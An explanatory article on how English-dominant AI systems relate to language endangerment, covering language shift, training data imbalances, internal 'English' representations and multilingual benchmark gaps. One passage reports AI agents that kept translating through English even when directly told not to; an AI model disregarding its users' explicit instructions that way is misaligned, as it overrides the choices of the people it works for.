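# English-dominant AI and the world's languages: effects on language use and who bears the costs

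## How do languages lose speakers, and how does an AI system learn a language?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from text to write, translate and answer questions. They work best in English, less well in many other widely written languages, and badly or not at all in thousands of smaller ones among the roughly 7,000 that people speak, largely because so much of the text that engineers can collect is in English. Linguists and AI researchers therefore ask whether these systems lead people to use a dominant language in place of their own, and whether that could add to the loss of languages. A dominant language is one with more power and wider use in a given place, and may be English or a national language such as Spanish or Hindi. These questions involve both how communities come to give up a language and how engineers build a model, two subjects that developed separately.

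### How a community stops using its language

Language shift happens when a community replaces its own language with another, usually over two or three generations. The anthropologist Susan Gal documented a case in the 1970s in Oberwart, a town in eastern Austria that had belonged to Hungary until 1921. Its farming families had spoken Hungarian for centuries and had long used German with outsiders. After the Second World War, people left farming for jobs where German was spoken, and Hungarian became associated with peasant life. Gal recorded which language each person used with which listener. The oldest people spoke Hungarian with nearly everyone. Others had switched to German with doctors and officials, and many parents still spoke Hungarian to each other but German to their children. Some of the youngest adults used Hungarian only with their grandparents and in prayer. Young women had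 shifted to German the most, because few of them wanted to marry a peasant.

Hungarian was in no danger, because millions of people across the border spoke it. But a language falls out of use when every community that speaks it switches to another, as Oberwart did.

The American sociolinguist Joshua Fishman set out the standard account of such cases in 1991. *Assessing Endangerment* (Lewis and Simons 2010) restates it in terms of domains of use, which are spheres of life, such as home, school, work or worship, in which people normally use one language. Habit becomes a norm, so that everyone expects Hungarian at the family table and German at the tax office. When those norms erode, people use the language in fewer domains. Parents may then judge that another language will be worth more to their children, and intergenerational transmission (children learning a language from their parents and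 elders) begins to fail, so the language loses speakers after it has lost uses. Parents make this choice, but schools, employers and governments strongly influence it. *A global profile of language development versus language endangerment* describes reversing language shift as bringing back the lost uses and adding new ones, such as writing and formal schooling.

A language can lose a domain without going into decline. Oberwart's families used German with outsiders for centuries and still raised their children in Hungarian. That changed when young people came to need German for the jobs and marriages they wanted. Mathematicians have modelled when a balance of this kind tips, but Fishman's account alone gives no threshold, which limits what it can predict about AI. A new activity that people carry out in a dominant language is one more lost domain, and its effect depends on how relevant it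 is to what parents want for their children.

Fishman also proposed an eight-level scale of disruption. Lewis and Simons found that it had too little detail for the languages closest to disappearing. They combined it with schemes from UNESCO and *Ethnologue*, a catalogue of the world's languages, to create the Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS). EGIDS has 13 levels, and higher numbers mean greater disruption.

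| EGIDS level | Label | Situation | UNESCO category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | International | People in many countries use it for a wide range of purposes | Safe |
| 1–2 | National, Regional | Government and mass media work in it, across a country or within a region | Safe |
| 3 | Trade | People with different first languages work and do business in it | Safe |
| 4–5 | Educational, Written | Public schools teach literacy in it (4), or part of the community writes it effectively (5) | Safe |
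| 6a | Vigorous | All generations speak it and children learn it first | Safe |
| 6b | Threatened | All generations speak it, but only some parents pass it on | Vulnerable |
| 7 | Shifting | Parents speak it among themselves and none pass it on | Definitely endangered |
| 8a | Moribund | Only the grandparents' generation still speaks it actively | Severely endangered |
| 8b | Nearly extinct | The last speakers are grandparents or older and seldom get to use it | Critically endangered |
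| 9 | Dormant | It survives as a symbol of identity, without proficient speakers | Extinct |
| 10 | Extinct | No community identifies with it any longer | Extinct |

The important distinction is between levels 6a and 6b. Fishman thought most minority communities stood at his level 6, which covers both. Lewis and Simons split that level because a community drifting towards 7 needs different help from one moving up towards 5. They also thought it virtually impossible for most minority languages to reach level 1. A language can be at 6a without writing, schools or computers as long as children learn it at home, and UNESCO's scheme counts such a language as safe. The lack of a working chatbot would therefore make a language endangered on this scale only if it changed which language parents speak to their children.

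### How many languages are endangered

SIL Global, the Christian linguistic organisation that publishes *Ethnologue*, estimates an EGIDS level for every language in each country where people speak it, according to Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages*. The 2026 edition of *Ethnologue* lists 7,170 living languages. According to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026), "living" includes languages that nobody speaks as a first language any more, provided a community still ties its identity to them.

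Counts of endangered languages vary. Study International's *11 severely endangered languages in the world* gives 3,193 out of 7,159, or 45%. In December 2026, Glottolog, a scholarly catalogue that pools assessments from several sources, classed 4,169 of 6,875 languages as threatened or worse, or 61%, excluding those already extinct. Most of these were in the milder categories, threatened (1,622) and shifting (1,818), while 425 were moribund and 304 nearly extinct. The 45% and 61% figures differ because they are based on different sources and judgements, so the gap between them should not be read as a trend.

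Most of these languages have few speakers. Lewis and Simons counted 3,524 with fewer than 10,000 speakers each, just over half of the languages then known. Just under half of all people are native speakers of one of only 20 languages, according to *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on machine translation. Endangered languages make up almost half of all languages, but their speakers are around 1% of humanity. CCR Voices' *Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) help or hinder the survival of minority languages* cites *Ethnologue* for a total of some 88 million such speakers.

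Languages were also disappearing long before computers. Criado (2026), in *The collapse of the ‘Tower of Babel’*, reports on a study in *Science* that estimates linguistic diversity peaked between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago, at about ten times today's number of languages. Because the decline already has other causes, any effect of AI will be hard to isolate.

### Shift usually goes to the national language

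People shift to English where it is the language of the state, as in Australia or the United States. Elsewhere they mostly shift to another national language. People in Oberwart shifted to German, as have many families on Germany's North Frisian coast, where Study International reports that the number of North Frisian speakers fell from about 30,000 to about 8,000 over 150 years. *Oral to Web* (2026), a project to record the minority languages of Bangladesh, shows that the pressure on them comes from Bengali.

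Indonesia has 425 endangered languages, more than any other country. CCR Voices calls this the direct result of a policy that made Indonesian the only language of schooling and government. The policy surely matters, but Indonesia also has more languages to lose, with over 700 in total, and a count of endangered languages can't show how much each factor contributes.

For AI, this means that the gap between national languages and smaller ones matters, as well as the gap between English and all other languages. A model that worked as well in Indonesian as in English, but in none of Indonesia's smaller languages, would end one disadvantage for Indonesian speakers. It might well also strengthen the pull that Indonesian already has on speakers of the smaller languages. This second effect is a prediction, since the history of language shift shows only that the pull exists.

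### Archived online, or used online

In *Digital Language Death* (2013), the computational linguist András Kornai applied the idea of language death to the internet. About 2,500 languages were then generally considered endangered, but he argued that this figure vastly understated the danger because fewer than 5% of all languages could still "ascend to the digital realm". He made this forecast years before companies released chatbots built on large language models.

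*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026), a conceptual paper on the Hakka language in Taiwan, distinguishes digital heritage, which means keeping documents of a language, from digital vitality, which means sustaining communication in it. A scanned grammar, a dictionary and a set of recordings can sit on a server for decades while no one sends a message in the language. *Oral to Web* is an example of digital heritage for small languages. The project documented 14 endangered languages of Bangladesh, with 309 minutes of audio for Marma and 64 for Gurkhali, which is enough for linguists to do useful analysis. Several of the languages, including Chak and Pangkhua, already had established writing systems and were endangered anyway, so being able to write a language evidently doesn't keep it in use.

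The distinction also applies to AI. Chang points out that a model may nominally generate a minority language while spelling it inconsistently or mixing in words from the dominant one. If speakers have to change languages to get a task done, listing their language as supported has not given it a new domain of use. Chang also warns against treating every change of language as a loss, since multilingual people often switch because they want to.

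### How engineers build a language model

Developers begin by collecting text. They use programs called crawlers to copy enormous numbers of public web pages, then add books, computer code and other material. They remove duplicates and junk, and use an automatic classifier to sort the rest by language. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026), an index of the data and tools available for 8,168 languages, treats such collections as the raw material of the whole field. FineWeb2, one of the broadest it lists, has text in 1,871 languages. Crawlers can't collect text in a language that people only speak, and text in a language the classifier doesn't recognise may be mislabelled or discarded.

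Next, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes and produces. The most common method builds the tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single characters (or the bytes that encode them), finds the pair that most often occurs side by side, adds that pair as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often 100,000 tokens or more. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words from a language that is rare in the sample stay in several pieces.

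Then comes pretraining, which takes most of the computing power. The model sees a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The text itself supplies the right answer, and the model's error, known as the loss, is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to reduce the loss. Over trillions of tokens the model picks up spelling and grammar this way, along with a great many facts, because all of them help to predict the next token.

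Each token counts once in that sum, so a language that supplies one token in ten thousand supplies about one ten-thousandth of the terms. Improving the model's English can therefore lower the total loss much further than improving its performance in that language. But the model's ability in a language doesn't fall in strict proportion to that language's share of the data, because the same parameters handle all languages and some of what the model learns from English text carries over.

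A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as a web page might. To make it answer, developers train it further on examples of requests with good replies. They then have people or other models compare alternative replies, and adjust the model towards the replies judged better. Safety training is part of this stage, in which developers include harmful requests and reward the model for declining them. All of this training uses examples and judges in particular languages. For languages where developers have few examples or judges, they depend on the behaviour carrying over from languages where they have many.

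A published list of a model's languages therefore shows only that some text in each language went into training, not how much there was or how well the model handles the language. Massoud and Ahmadi note that Apertus, an open model, covers 1,849 languages, but they treat this kind of coverage as a claim rather than an established fact.

### Endangered, low-resource and non-standard

AI researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or speech to train on. They use the term loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi found it, or a similar one, in the titles and abstracts of 4,789 research papers, applied to 1,073 languages with from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. The label covers at least three groups of people, and AI affects each group differently.

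In communities with endangered languages, fewer children are learning the language, or none are. These communities are often tiny, and no data collection drive will get as much text as the web holds from a few dozen elderly speakers. The 64 minutes of Gurkhali come to perhaps ten thousand words at ordinary speaking speed. A model could help such a community with transcription or teaching materials, but children would still need people to speak the language with.

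Javanese and Nigerian Pidgin are in a different position. Javanese has well over 60 million speakers, but Indonesian dominates schooling and official writing on Java, so the written record is small for a language of that size. Nigerian Pidgin is a lingua franca, a language that people with different mother tongues use with one another, and it is mostly spoken. *DONDO* (2026) is a set of open speech-recognition models for African languages. The indigenous languages it covers have about 115 million native speakers, and counting second-language users of Pidgin, Hausa, Wolof and others raises the total to about 290 million. The immediate problem for these speakers is that AI systems serve them poorly. Funding can do much to fix this, because there are millions of people to record and a large public to serve.

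Speakers of non-standard varieties can be badly served even when their language has abundant data. Arabic is among the 20 best-resourced languages in Massoud and Ahmadi's index, but researchers describe several Arabic dialects as low-resource. Chang explains that a large collection may consist mainly of standardised writing, official documents or a single dialect, and contain little everyday speech or local vocabulary. A model's average score for "Arabic" or "English" can then rise while its performance on a particular dialect does not improve. A model may also understand a dialect well but answer in the standard form, which puts pressure on the dialect even if no one switches to another language.

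## Why do AI systems work best in English?

Pretraining gives every token equal weight, so a model's skill in a language depends first on how much text in that language ends up in the training data. English has the most text on the web to begin with, and engineers built several of the later steps for English first.

### The language mix of the web

English is the first language of roughly 5% of people, but about half of all websites use it. *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), by the web survey firm W3Techs, puts English at 49.6% in February 2026, with Spanish and German next at 6.0% each. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) gives English nearly half of all web addresses. In the W3Techs data, the English share rose from 55.6% in 2015 to 63.6% in 2022 before falling, but some of that movement is probably an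 artefact of measurement. The same data show German dropping from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and then recovering, and it's hard to believe that the real share of German sites changed that much in a few years.

OBDILCI, a group that tracks languages on the internet, reports very different figures in *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026), with English at only about 20% of web pages and Chinese at 19%. Some of its figures are estimates, and they depend heavily on which sites are counted. Among the million most visited sites, Chinese falls below 3%.

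English's share of crawled web pages matters most for AI, because many open training collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) classified about 40% of the documents in almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots as English. That is about eight times the share of people who speak English natively, though the comparison somewhat overstates the mismatch, because many people who write English online learned it as a second language. Common Crawl considers English over-represented, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to submit web addresses for it to crawl.

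### What filtering leaves

Penedo and colleagues sorted the remaining 60% with a classifier that recognises 1,880 languages. Even when the classifier has a label for a small language, pages misclassified from a larger related language can outnumber the genuine ones. Suppose the larger language has 10 million pages and the classifier wrongly assigns one in a thousand of them to a smaller relative that has 1,000 genuine pages. The smaller language's collection then holds 10,000 wrong pages and 1,000 right ones. Penedo and colleagues found that more than 90% of some collections was really in the larger language, and that about a third of the languages had contamination above 10%. They removed much of this contamination with lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others.

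Standard tests tend to miss the problem because they use clean text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked more than eighty annotators to label real web text in 109 languages and varieties, then ran eight popular classifiers on it. They found that existing tests overestimated the classifiers' accuracy on web text for many languages. One likely reason is that religious text is the main training material for many small languages, so a classifier learns to recognise scripture and does badly on forum posts.

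The finished FineWeb2 collection covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, and in 70% of all the combinations, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model can learn a good deal of grammar from such text, but little of how people talk about a bus timetable or a blood test.

Researchers knew about this imbalance before chatbots became popular. In 2020, Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by the amount of raw text and annotated data available for each. Nearly nine in ten of the languages fell into the bottom class, and only seven languages were in the top one. Penedo and colleagues later used the same classes to describe the languages on which they tested their methods.

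Filtering for quality also started with English. With two widely used classifiers, FineWeb-edu (which scores pages for educational value) and DCLM (which selects text that resembles instructions), a model can reach the same performance on as little as a tenth of the text. Both were for English only, according to *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026). Other groups later built multilingual versions, and Sabolčec and colleagues found a way to make one with fewer resources. They translated a sample of pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the English classifiers, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. Models trained on the pages this network selected did about as well as models trained on existing multilingual selections, with no loss on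 tests of regional and cultural knowledge.

Using an English standard therefore seems to do little measurable harm, at least in the 20 or so languages with enough benchmarks to tell. Having too little text is a harder problem. Sabolčec and colleagues kept the best 10% of pages in each language, but in a language with only 500 pages, discarding the other 450 would leave too little text.

### From raw model to product

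Developers publish little about who writes and rates the answers used to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, so the evidence on this step is indirect. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) notes that researchers often build multilingual datasets by translating English ones. Google's Gemma 2 received most of its instruction training in English, according to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). That paper also reports that the pattern of internal activity marking the assistant role is stronger in languages with more data, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Gemma 2 and 0.53 in Meta's Llama 3.3, which officially supports eight languages. Two models are too few to show whether the training mix explains the difference.

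Cross-lingual transfer, in which training in some languages improves a model in others, makes up for part of the imbalance. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) describes experiments that varied the number of languages in this later stage of training. Models did nearly as well in a well-resourced language when they trained only on other languages as when they trained on that language too. For low-resource languages, where developers have the fewest examples, models often needed examples in the language itself, most clearly in the case of the smallest model.

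Companies presumably invest most in languages where they expect paying customers, but they rarely if ever publish revenue by language. The languages they officially support give a hint of their priorities. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more languages than the eight it officially supports, according to *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026). Expected revenue doesn't explain every choice, though. Microsoft released machine translation for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in May 2013. Somali, Cantonese and Igbo still had none at that time, according to Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*.

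### Where developers put their effort

Occhini and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to measure how developers divide their effort among languages. They listed 6,003 languages with at least one documented word and a known location. They then used archived copies of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models and datasets, to count how many of each were tagged with each language every December from 2020 to 2025.

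If $k$ is a language's rank by number of models, a power law gives its count as

$$x(k) = \frac{C}{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and a larger $\alpha$ means a steeper fall. Occhini and colleagues found that two such curves fit better than one. For the top languages $\alpha$ is 0.89, so a language at twice the rank has a little over half as many models. The curve steepens near rank 116, where Maithili stands, and beyond it $\alpha$ is 1.69, so doubling the rank leaves less than a third. With few exceptions, the languages above the break are official languages of states or international bodies. English stands out even among the top languages, with about ten times as many models as the curve for that group predicts.

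The Gini coefficient is 0.910, on a scale where 0 means every language has equally many models and 1 means a single language has them all. It rises to 0.966 when only resources that each cover only one language are counted. Occhini and colleagues also checked the pattern against benchmarks described in the research literature. Beyond about rank 196, a language is more likely than not to have no benchmark.

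Among the 1,732 languages with at least one model, speaker numbers account for only about 30% of the variation in model counts ($R^2 = 0.304$, on logarithmic scales). A language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models on average. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, has about 85 million speakers but only 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. North, Inari and South Sámi, spoken in the far north of Europe, also have unusually many models for their number of speakers.

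Occhini and colleagues attribute the European surplus to the European Union's support for minority languages. That is plausible for the Sámi languages, and Nigerian Pidgin, which has no official status in Nigeria, shows the reverse. Breton fits less well, because France's only official language is French. Latin and Ancient Greek also have many models without state support, probably because scholars value them and their texts are out of copyright. The Sámi languages, Breton, Latin and Ancient Greek all have institutions, such as schools, universities or churches, that have produced and kept written text. In one of the study's regressions, the existence of a Bible translation was the strongest predictor of a language's model count.

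A country's wealth alone doesn't ensure that models exist for its languages. At least one model exists for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia.

### Is the inequality widening?

Occhini and colleagues also claim that the gap between English and other languages is growing exponentially. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that effort is concentrated.

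The gap has certainly grown in absolute numbers. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom gained about four. But a model's presence on Hugging Face shows only that someone put work into a language, as Occhini and colleagues acknowledge, not that the model is good. They also call English over-resourced, because another English model adds little to what English speakers already have. The gap in uploads can therefore grow without any change in what English and Igbo speakers can do with AI. The two Gini figures don't show a trend either, since they compare two ways of counting, not two dates.

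A bigger difficulty is that the most widely used systems each cover many languages. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 supports 201 languages and dialects, and Google trained Gemma 3 on more than 140. One such release might do more for Igbo speakers than a hundred small Igbo models. As a check, Occhini and colleagues removed multilingual systems from the count and found even more concentration, but speakers of smaller languages mostly depend on those systems.

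They also estimated how many speakers had at least one conversational model in their language between 2020 and 2024. That number grew faster than adoption of mobile phones or personal computers did at the same stage. They interpret this as hype followed by lock-in, but rapidly broadening access would look the same at first. Nominal coverage is also weak evidence, for the same reasons as any published list of a model's languages. Only scores on the same tests, in the same languages, over several years could show whether the quality gap is widening.

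### A measure of which languages are ready

Many languages have few AI tools although the conditions for building them exist. To find these languages, Occhini and colleagues built the Language AI Readiness Index, EQUATE. It combines 29 features in three groups: AI resources such as text and datasets, digital infrastructure such as internet access, and socioeconomic conditions such as education. Surveys of experts supplied the weights. The score for language $i$ is

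$$S_i = \left(G_{i,1}\, G_{i,2}\, G_{i,3}\right)^{1/3} \prod_{b} \bigl(1 - w_b(1 - x_{i,b})\bigr)$$

where the three $G$ terms are the group scores, $x_{i,b}$ is 1 if the language has a yes-or-no feature $b$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_b$ is the penalty for lacking it. Because the index multiplies the group scores, strength in one group can't fully make up for weakness in another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.43 before penalties, while their ordinary average is 0.63.

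By this measure, more than a thousand languages beyond the well-served ones have the foundations for language technology. Of these, 597 have fewer than three models or tools, and most of those are spoken in Africa and Asia. Moroccan Arabic, which over 90% of Morocco's roughly 40 million people speak, is one language with good infrastructure but little technology. Developers have tended to work on Modern Standard Arabic instead.

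The index is more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for ranking languages precisely. It places each language at a single point on the map and uses regional or national statistics for that place, so a poor minority in a rich region can look better prepared than it is. It also measures only feasibility. Occhini and colleagues say that only direct work with speakers can establish whether a community wants the technology.

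### Strong offline, nearly absent online

In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) compared how strong languages are in daily life with how visible they are online. Their "vitality" score for each of 7,613 languages combines the number of first-language speakers with the EGIDS level. Their "digitality" score combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, Hugging Face and an index of language archives. They divided the languages into four groups.

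| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6% |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27% |

Javanese has tens of millions of speakers but very little presence online, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a great deal. Khanna and Li describe all of the roughly 2,000 Invisible Giants as languages with millions of speakers, which can't be right, because only about 400 languages have even one million and many of those are Strongholds. "High" vitality means only that a language scores above a dividing line, and that line is low, since more than half of all languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers. The error doesn't undo their important finding that around a quarter of the world's languages are comparatively healthy offline but barely exist in the material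 models learn from.

Khanna and Li attribute the pattern to colonial history because the Invisible Giants are concentrated in formerly colonised regions, while even small European languages are well represented online. Their map is consistent with this explanation, but it can't separate the effects of colonial policy from those of present-day income, literacy or a preference for speech over writing. They also predict a feedback loop in which poor AI discourages people from using a language online, leaving less text to train the next model. They have no data over time to test this.

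### Do models work in English on the inside?

A model can answer in Swahili after seeing far more English than Swahili, which raises the question of whether it handles the request in English internally. A model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Normally only the last layer's state goes to the output step, which turns it into probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies that step early, to a middle layer:

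$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$$

where $W_U$ is the model's own table for converting hidden states into token scores. Researchers can then see which words the middle layers favour. In 2024 Chris Wendler and colleagues used it on Meta's Llama-2 and found English words in the middle layers even when neither the input nor the output was English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found something similar in newer models. Words that carry meaning often appeared in English first and changed into the target language later. They also steered the models' output by adding directions to the hidden states, and directions derived from English worked better than those derived from the output language. Gemma was the most English-centred model, and Aya, which was designed to be multilingual, was the least. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports that the middle-to-upper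 layers of Llama-2 were mostly English when the input was Chinese, while those of BLOOM held a wider mix of languages.

How English a model's internal states look also depends on how they are measured. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the logit lens with a method that identifies which language's typical hidden states a given state most resembles. On the same states, the logit lens gave English much more weight, perhaps partly because the output step favours English words. Bayazit and colleagues also found a weaker English bias in Aya than in Llama-2, and the weakest in Apertus, the open model with very broad language coverage. Instruction training, which they had expected to push models towards English, made little difference.

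In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) changed a model's hidden states to test whether they affect the output, which reading them can't show. They took sentences that a small Gemma 3 model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied a single hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. When the successful run was translating into English, copying the state at layers 15 to 16 of 34 made the output switch to English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so it carried a language signal and no content. From layer 17, only the state from the matching sentence improved the content. In a reading test, accuracy was 22% when they copied that state at layer 16 and 71% when they copied it at layer 17.

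The asymmetry between English and other languages is more informative than the switch to English, which is unsurprising because those runs were going to end in English anyway. A specific non-English target language emerged only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models. I think this is the best evidence so far that English acts as a default in such models, though all three are small.

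*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes another reading of this evidence, in which languages share one space of concepts that leans towards English, so a model need not translate each question into English and then translate the answer back. This sharing helps speakers of other languages, because facts that the model learned from English text can then be available in their languages. It may also affect style. *I play of the cello* (2026) cites earlier findings that models overuse English-like vocabulary and syntax when they write in other languages.

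Some systems do translate openly. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) in several languages. Alibaba's Qwen3 used about half of its tool calls for translation, compared with 18% for the Indian model Sarvam, and two models kept working through English even when directly told not to. When researchers removed the translation tool, the models that had used it most gave less consistent results across languages. Working through English therefore helped these agents, and forbidding it would have left users worse off.

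## How much worse are AI systems in smaller languages?

On multiple-choice exams, the strongest models of late 2026 do almost as well in Yoruba, which more than 40 million people speak in and around Nigeria, as they do in English. The gap is wider when systems write in a smaller language or transcribe speech in it. For most of the world's languages, nobody has measured the gap.

### Exam scores have almost caught up

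Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* gives its Claude models' scores on Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages, as percentages of each model's English score. Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, reaches 99.8% in Spanish and 98.5% in Yoruba, the lowest score among the 14 non-English languages listed.

The figures were much lower in 2025. An early version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page listed 78.9% for Yoruba with Claude Opus 4, then the company's most capable model, and 46.1% with the small Claude Haiku 3.5. A later version added Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5.

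| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | 94.6% | 80.1% | 72.9% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.4% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Opus 4 | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.2% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Opus 4.1 | 98.1% | 96.8% | 95.7% | 89.8% | 80.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
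| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

In about a year and a half, the gap between English and Yoruba scores for Anthropic's best model shrank from 21 points to 1.5. Cheaper models also improved, and Haiku 5.5 now has a smaller gap than Opus 4.1 had in 2025.

Some of the rise may come from changes in how the models were tested. The older figures are based on a different translation of the exam, made by professional translators. Anthropic also ran the newest models at their highest effort setting, where they write out long reasoning before answering. These changes probably explain only a small part of the rise from 52.7% to 87.0%.

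The ratio can make a difference in errors look smaller than it is. Suppose a model answers 93% of the English questions correctly. At a ratio of 98.5%, it gets 84 questions in a thousand wrong in Yoruba and 70 in English, a difference few users would notice. At Haiku 5.5's ratio of 87%, it gets 191 wrong in Yoruba, nearly three times as many as in English. Guessing among four options earns 25%, which already gives a ratio of about 27%. And once a model answers nearly every English question correctly, only its scores in other languages can improve much, so the ratio drifts towards 100% on any exam that has become easy.

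Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that the model didn't answer. These make up at most 1.7% of the questions for any score, but Fable 5.2's remaining Yoruba gap is about the same size, so counting them all as wrong could roughly double it. Users who choose a cheaper setting may also see a larger gap than the table shows.

### What a translated exam measures

MMLU is an English test with four-option questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, computer science and law. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) assembles versions in 41 other languages. Professionals translated or corrected 14 of them, crowdsourced contributors translated 11, and the other 16 are machine translations. A bad translation can make a question impossible to answer, so translation errors tend to exaggerate the gap between English and other languages.

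The content of the questions has the opposite effect. Singh and colleagues asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 of the English originals, and the annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions about a region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the cultural labels and African culture for 1.1%. A model can learn about the US Constitution from English text and use that knowledge to answer questions in Yoruba. The exam has almost no questions on Nigerian law or Yoruba history, where English text would help a model less.

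*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a harder exam, with up to ten options per question and the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated every question, criticised its own translation and revised it, and a model from another company checked the result. Professional translators then rated samples in 15 of the languages. They gave the Yoruba translations 4.06 out of 5 for accuracy and the Korean ones 4.90. They rated the Yoruba law questions so poorly that Xuan and colleagues had that subject translated again.

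This method is cheap for its size, at around $80,000 in total, but it gives the exam the kind of Wolof and Yoruba that a language model writes. Another model may process this more easily than a speaker's own wording.

Models from early 2025 still showed large gaps between languages. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8% in English and 71.9% in Swahili, while Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 62.0% and 31.4%. InternLM3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 2.2% in Swahili, well below random guessing, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer.

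Both exams count only the option that the model picks. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that such tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. They looked at two related benchmarks, one with translated mathematics problems and one with local exam questions from many countries. Across six configurations of open models, scores on the translated problems closely followed scores on English mathematics (a rank correlation of 0.94), and scores on the local exam questions followed scores on English general knowledge (0.83). Neither benchmark predicted how users rated the models' answers on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies.

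Six data points are few, but Skorobogat and colleagues also sorted one model's mistakes by hand. On the mathematics problems in French, Russian and Thai, every mistake was a failure of reasoning, and none came from misreading the question. On the local exam questions in Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of mistakes were gaps in knowledge. They conclude that the errors are not linguistic. But an assistant that understands a Bengali speaker's question about Bangladesh and can't answer it is still a worse assistant for that person, and the cause may well be too little Bengali text in training.

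### Translating a text out and back again

To test whether models can write in other languages, Skorobogat and colleagues used an old method, round-trip translation. A model translates an English passage through a chain of four languages, one after another, and then back into English. They took 200 passages, including academic abstracts, slang and texts that depend on politeness or implied meaning, and sent each through eight chains. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared the English that came back with the original and deducted points:

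$$\text{score} = 100 - n_{\text{minor}} - 5\,n_{\text{major}} - 25\,n_{\text{critical}}$$

Minor errors are slightly awkward phrasings, major errors change the meaning, and critical errors destroy it or create a danger. A passage needs 80 points to pass.

An invented example, much shorter than the real passages, is "The clinic is closed on Friday, so take the last two tablets tonight." The South American chain runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. If the model's Quechua version drops "last" and turns "tonight" into "at night", the final English will be "The clinic is closed on Friday, so take two tablets at night", even if every later step is faultless. A patient could then take two every night. A judge who knows only English can spot this, and one critical error brings the score to 75, which fails.

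The table gives average scores for five of the 22 configurations tested. The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic.

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 89.9 | 75.4 | 84.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 88.9 | 85.1 | 43.7 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
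| Gemma 4 31B | 87.6 | 84.2 | 39.2 | 74.8 | 3.5 |
| GLM-5 (thinking) | 88.5 | 84.5 | 26.5 | 49.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.8 | 70.1 | 8.9 | 16.8 | 1.0 |

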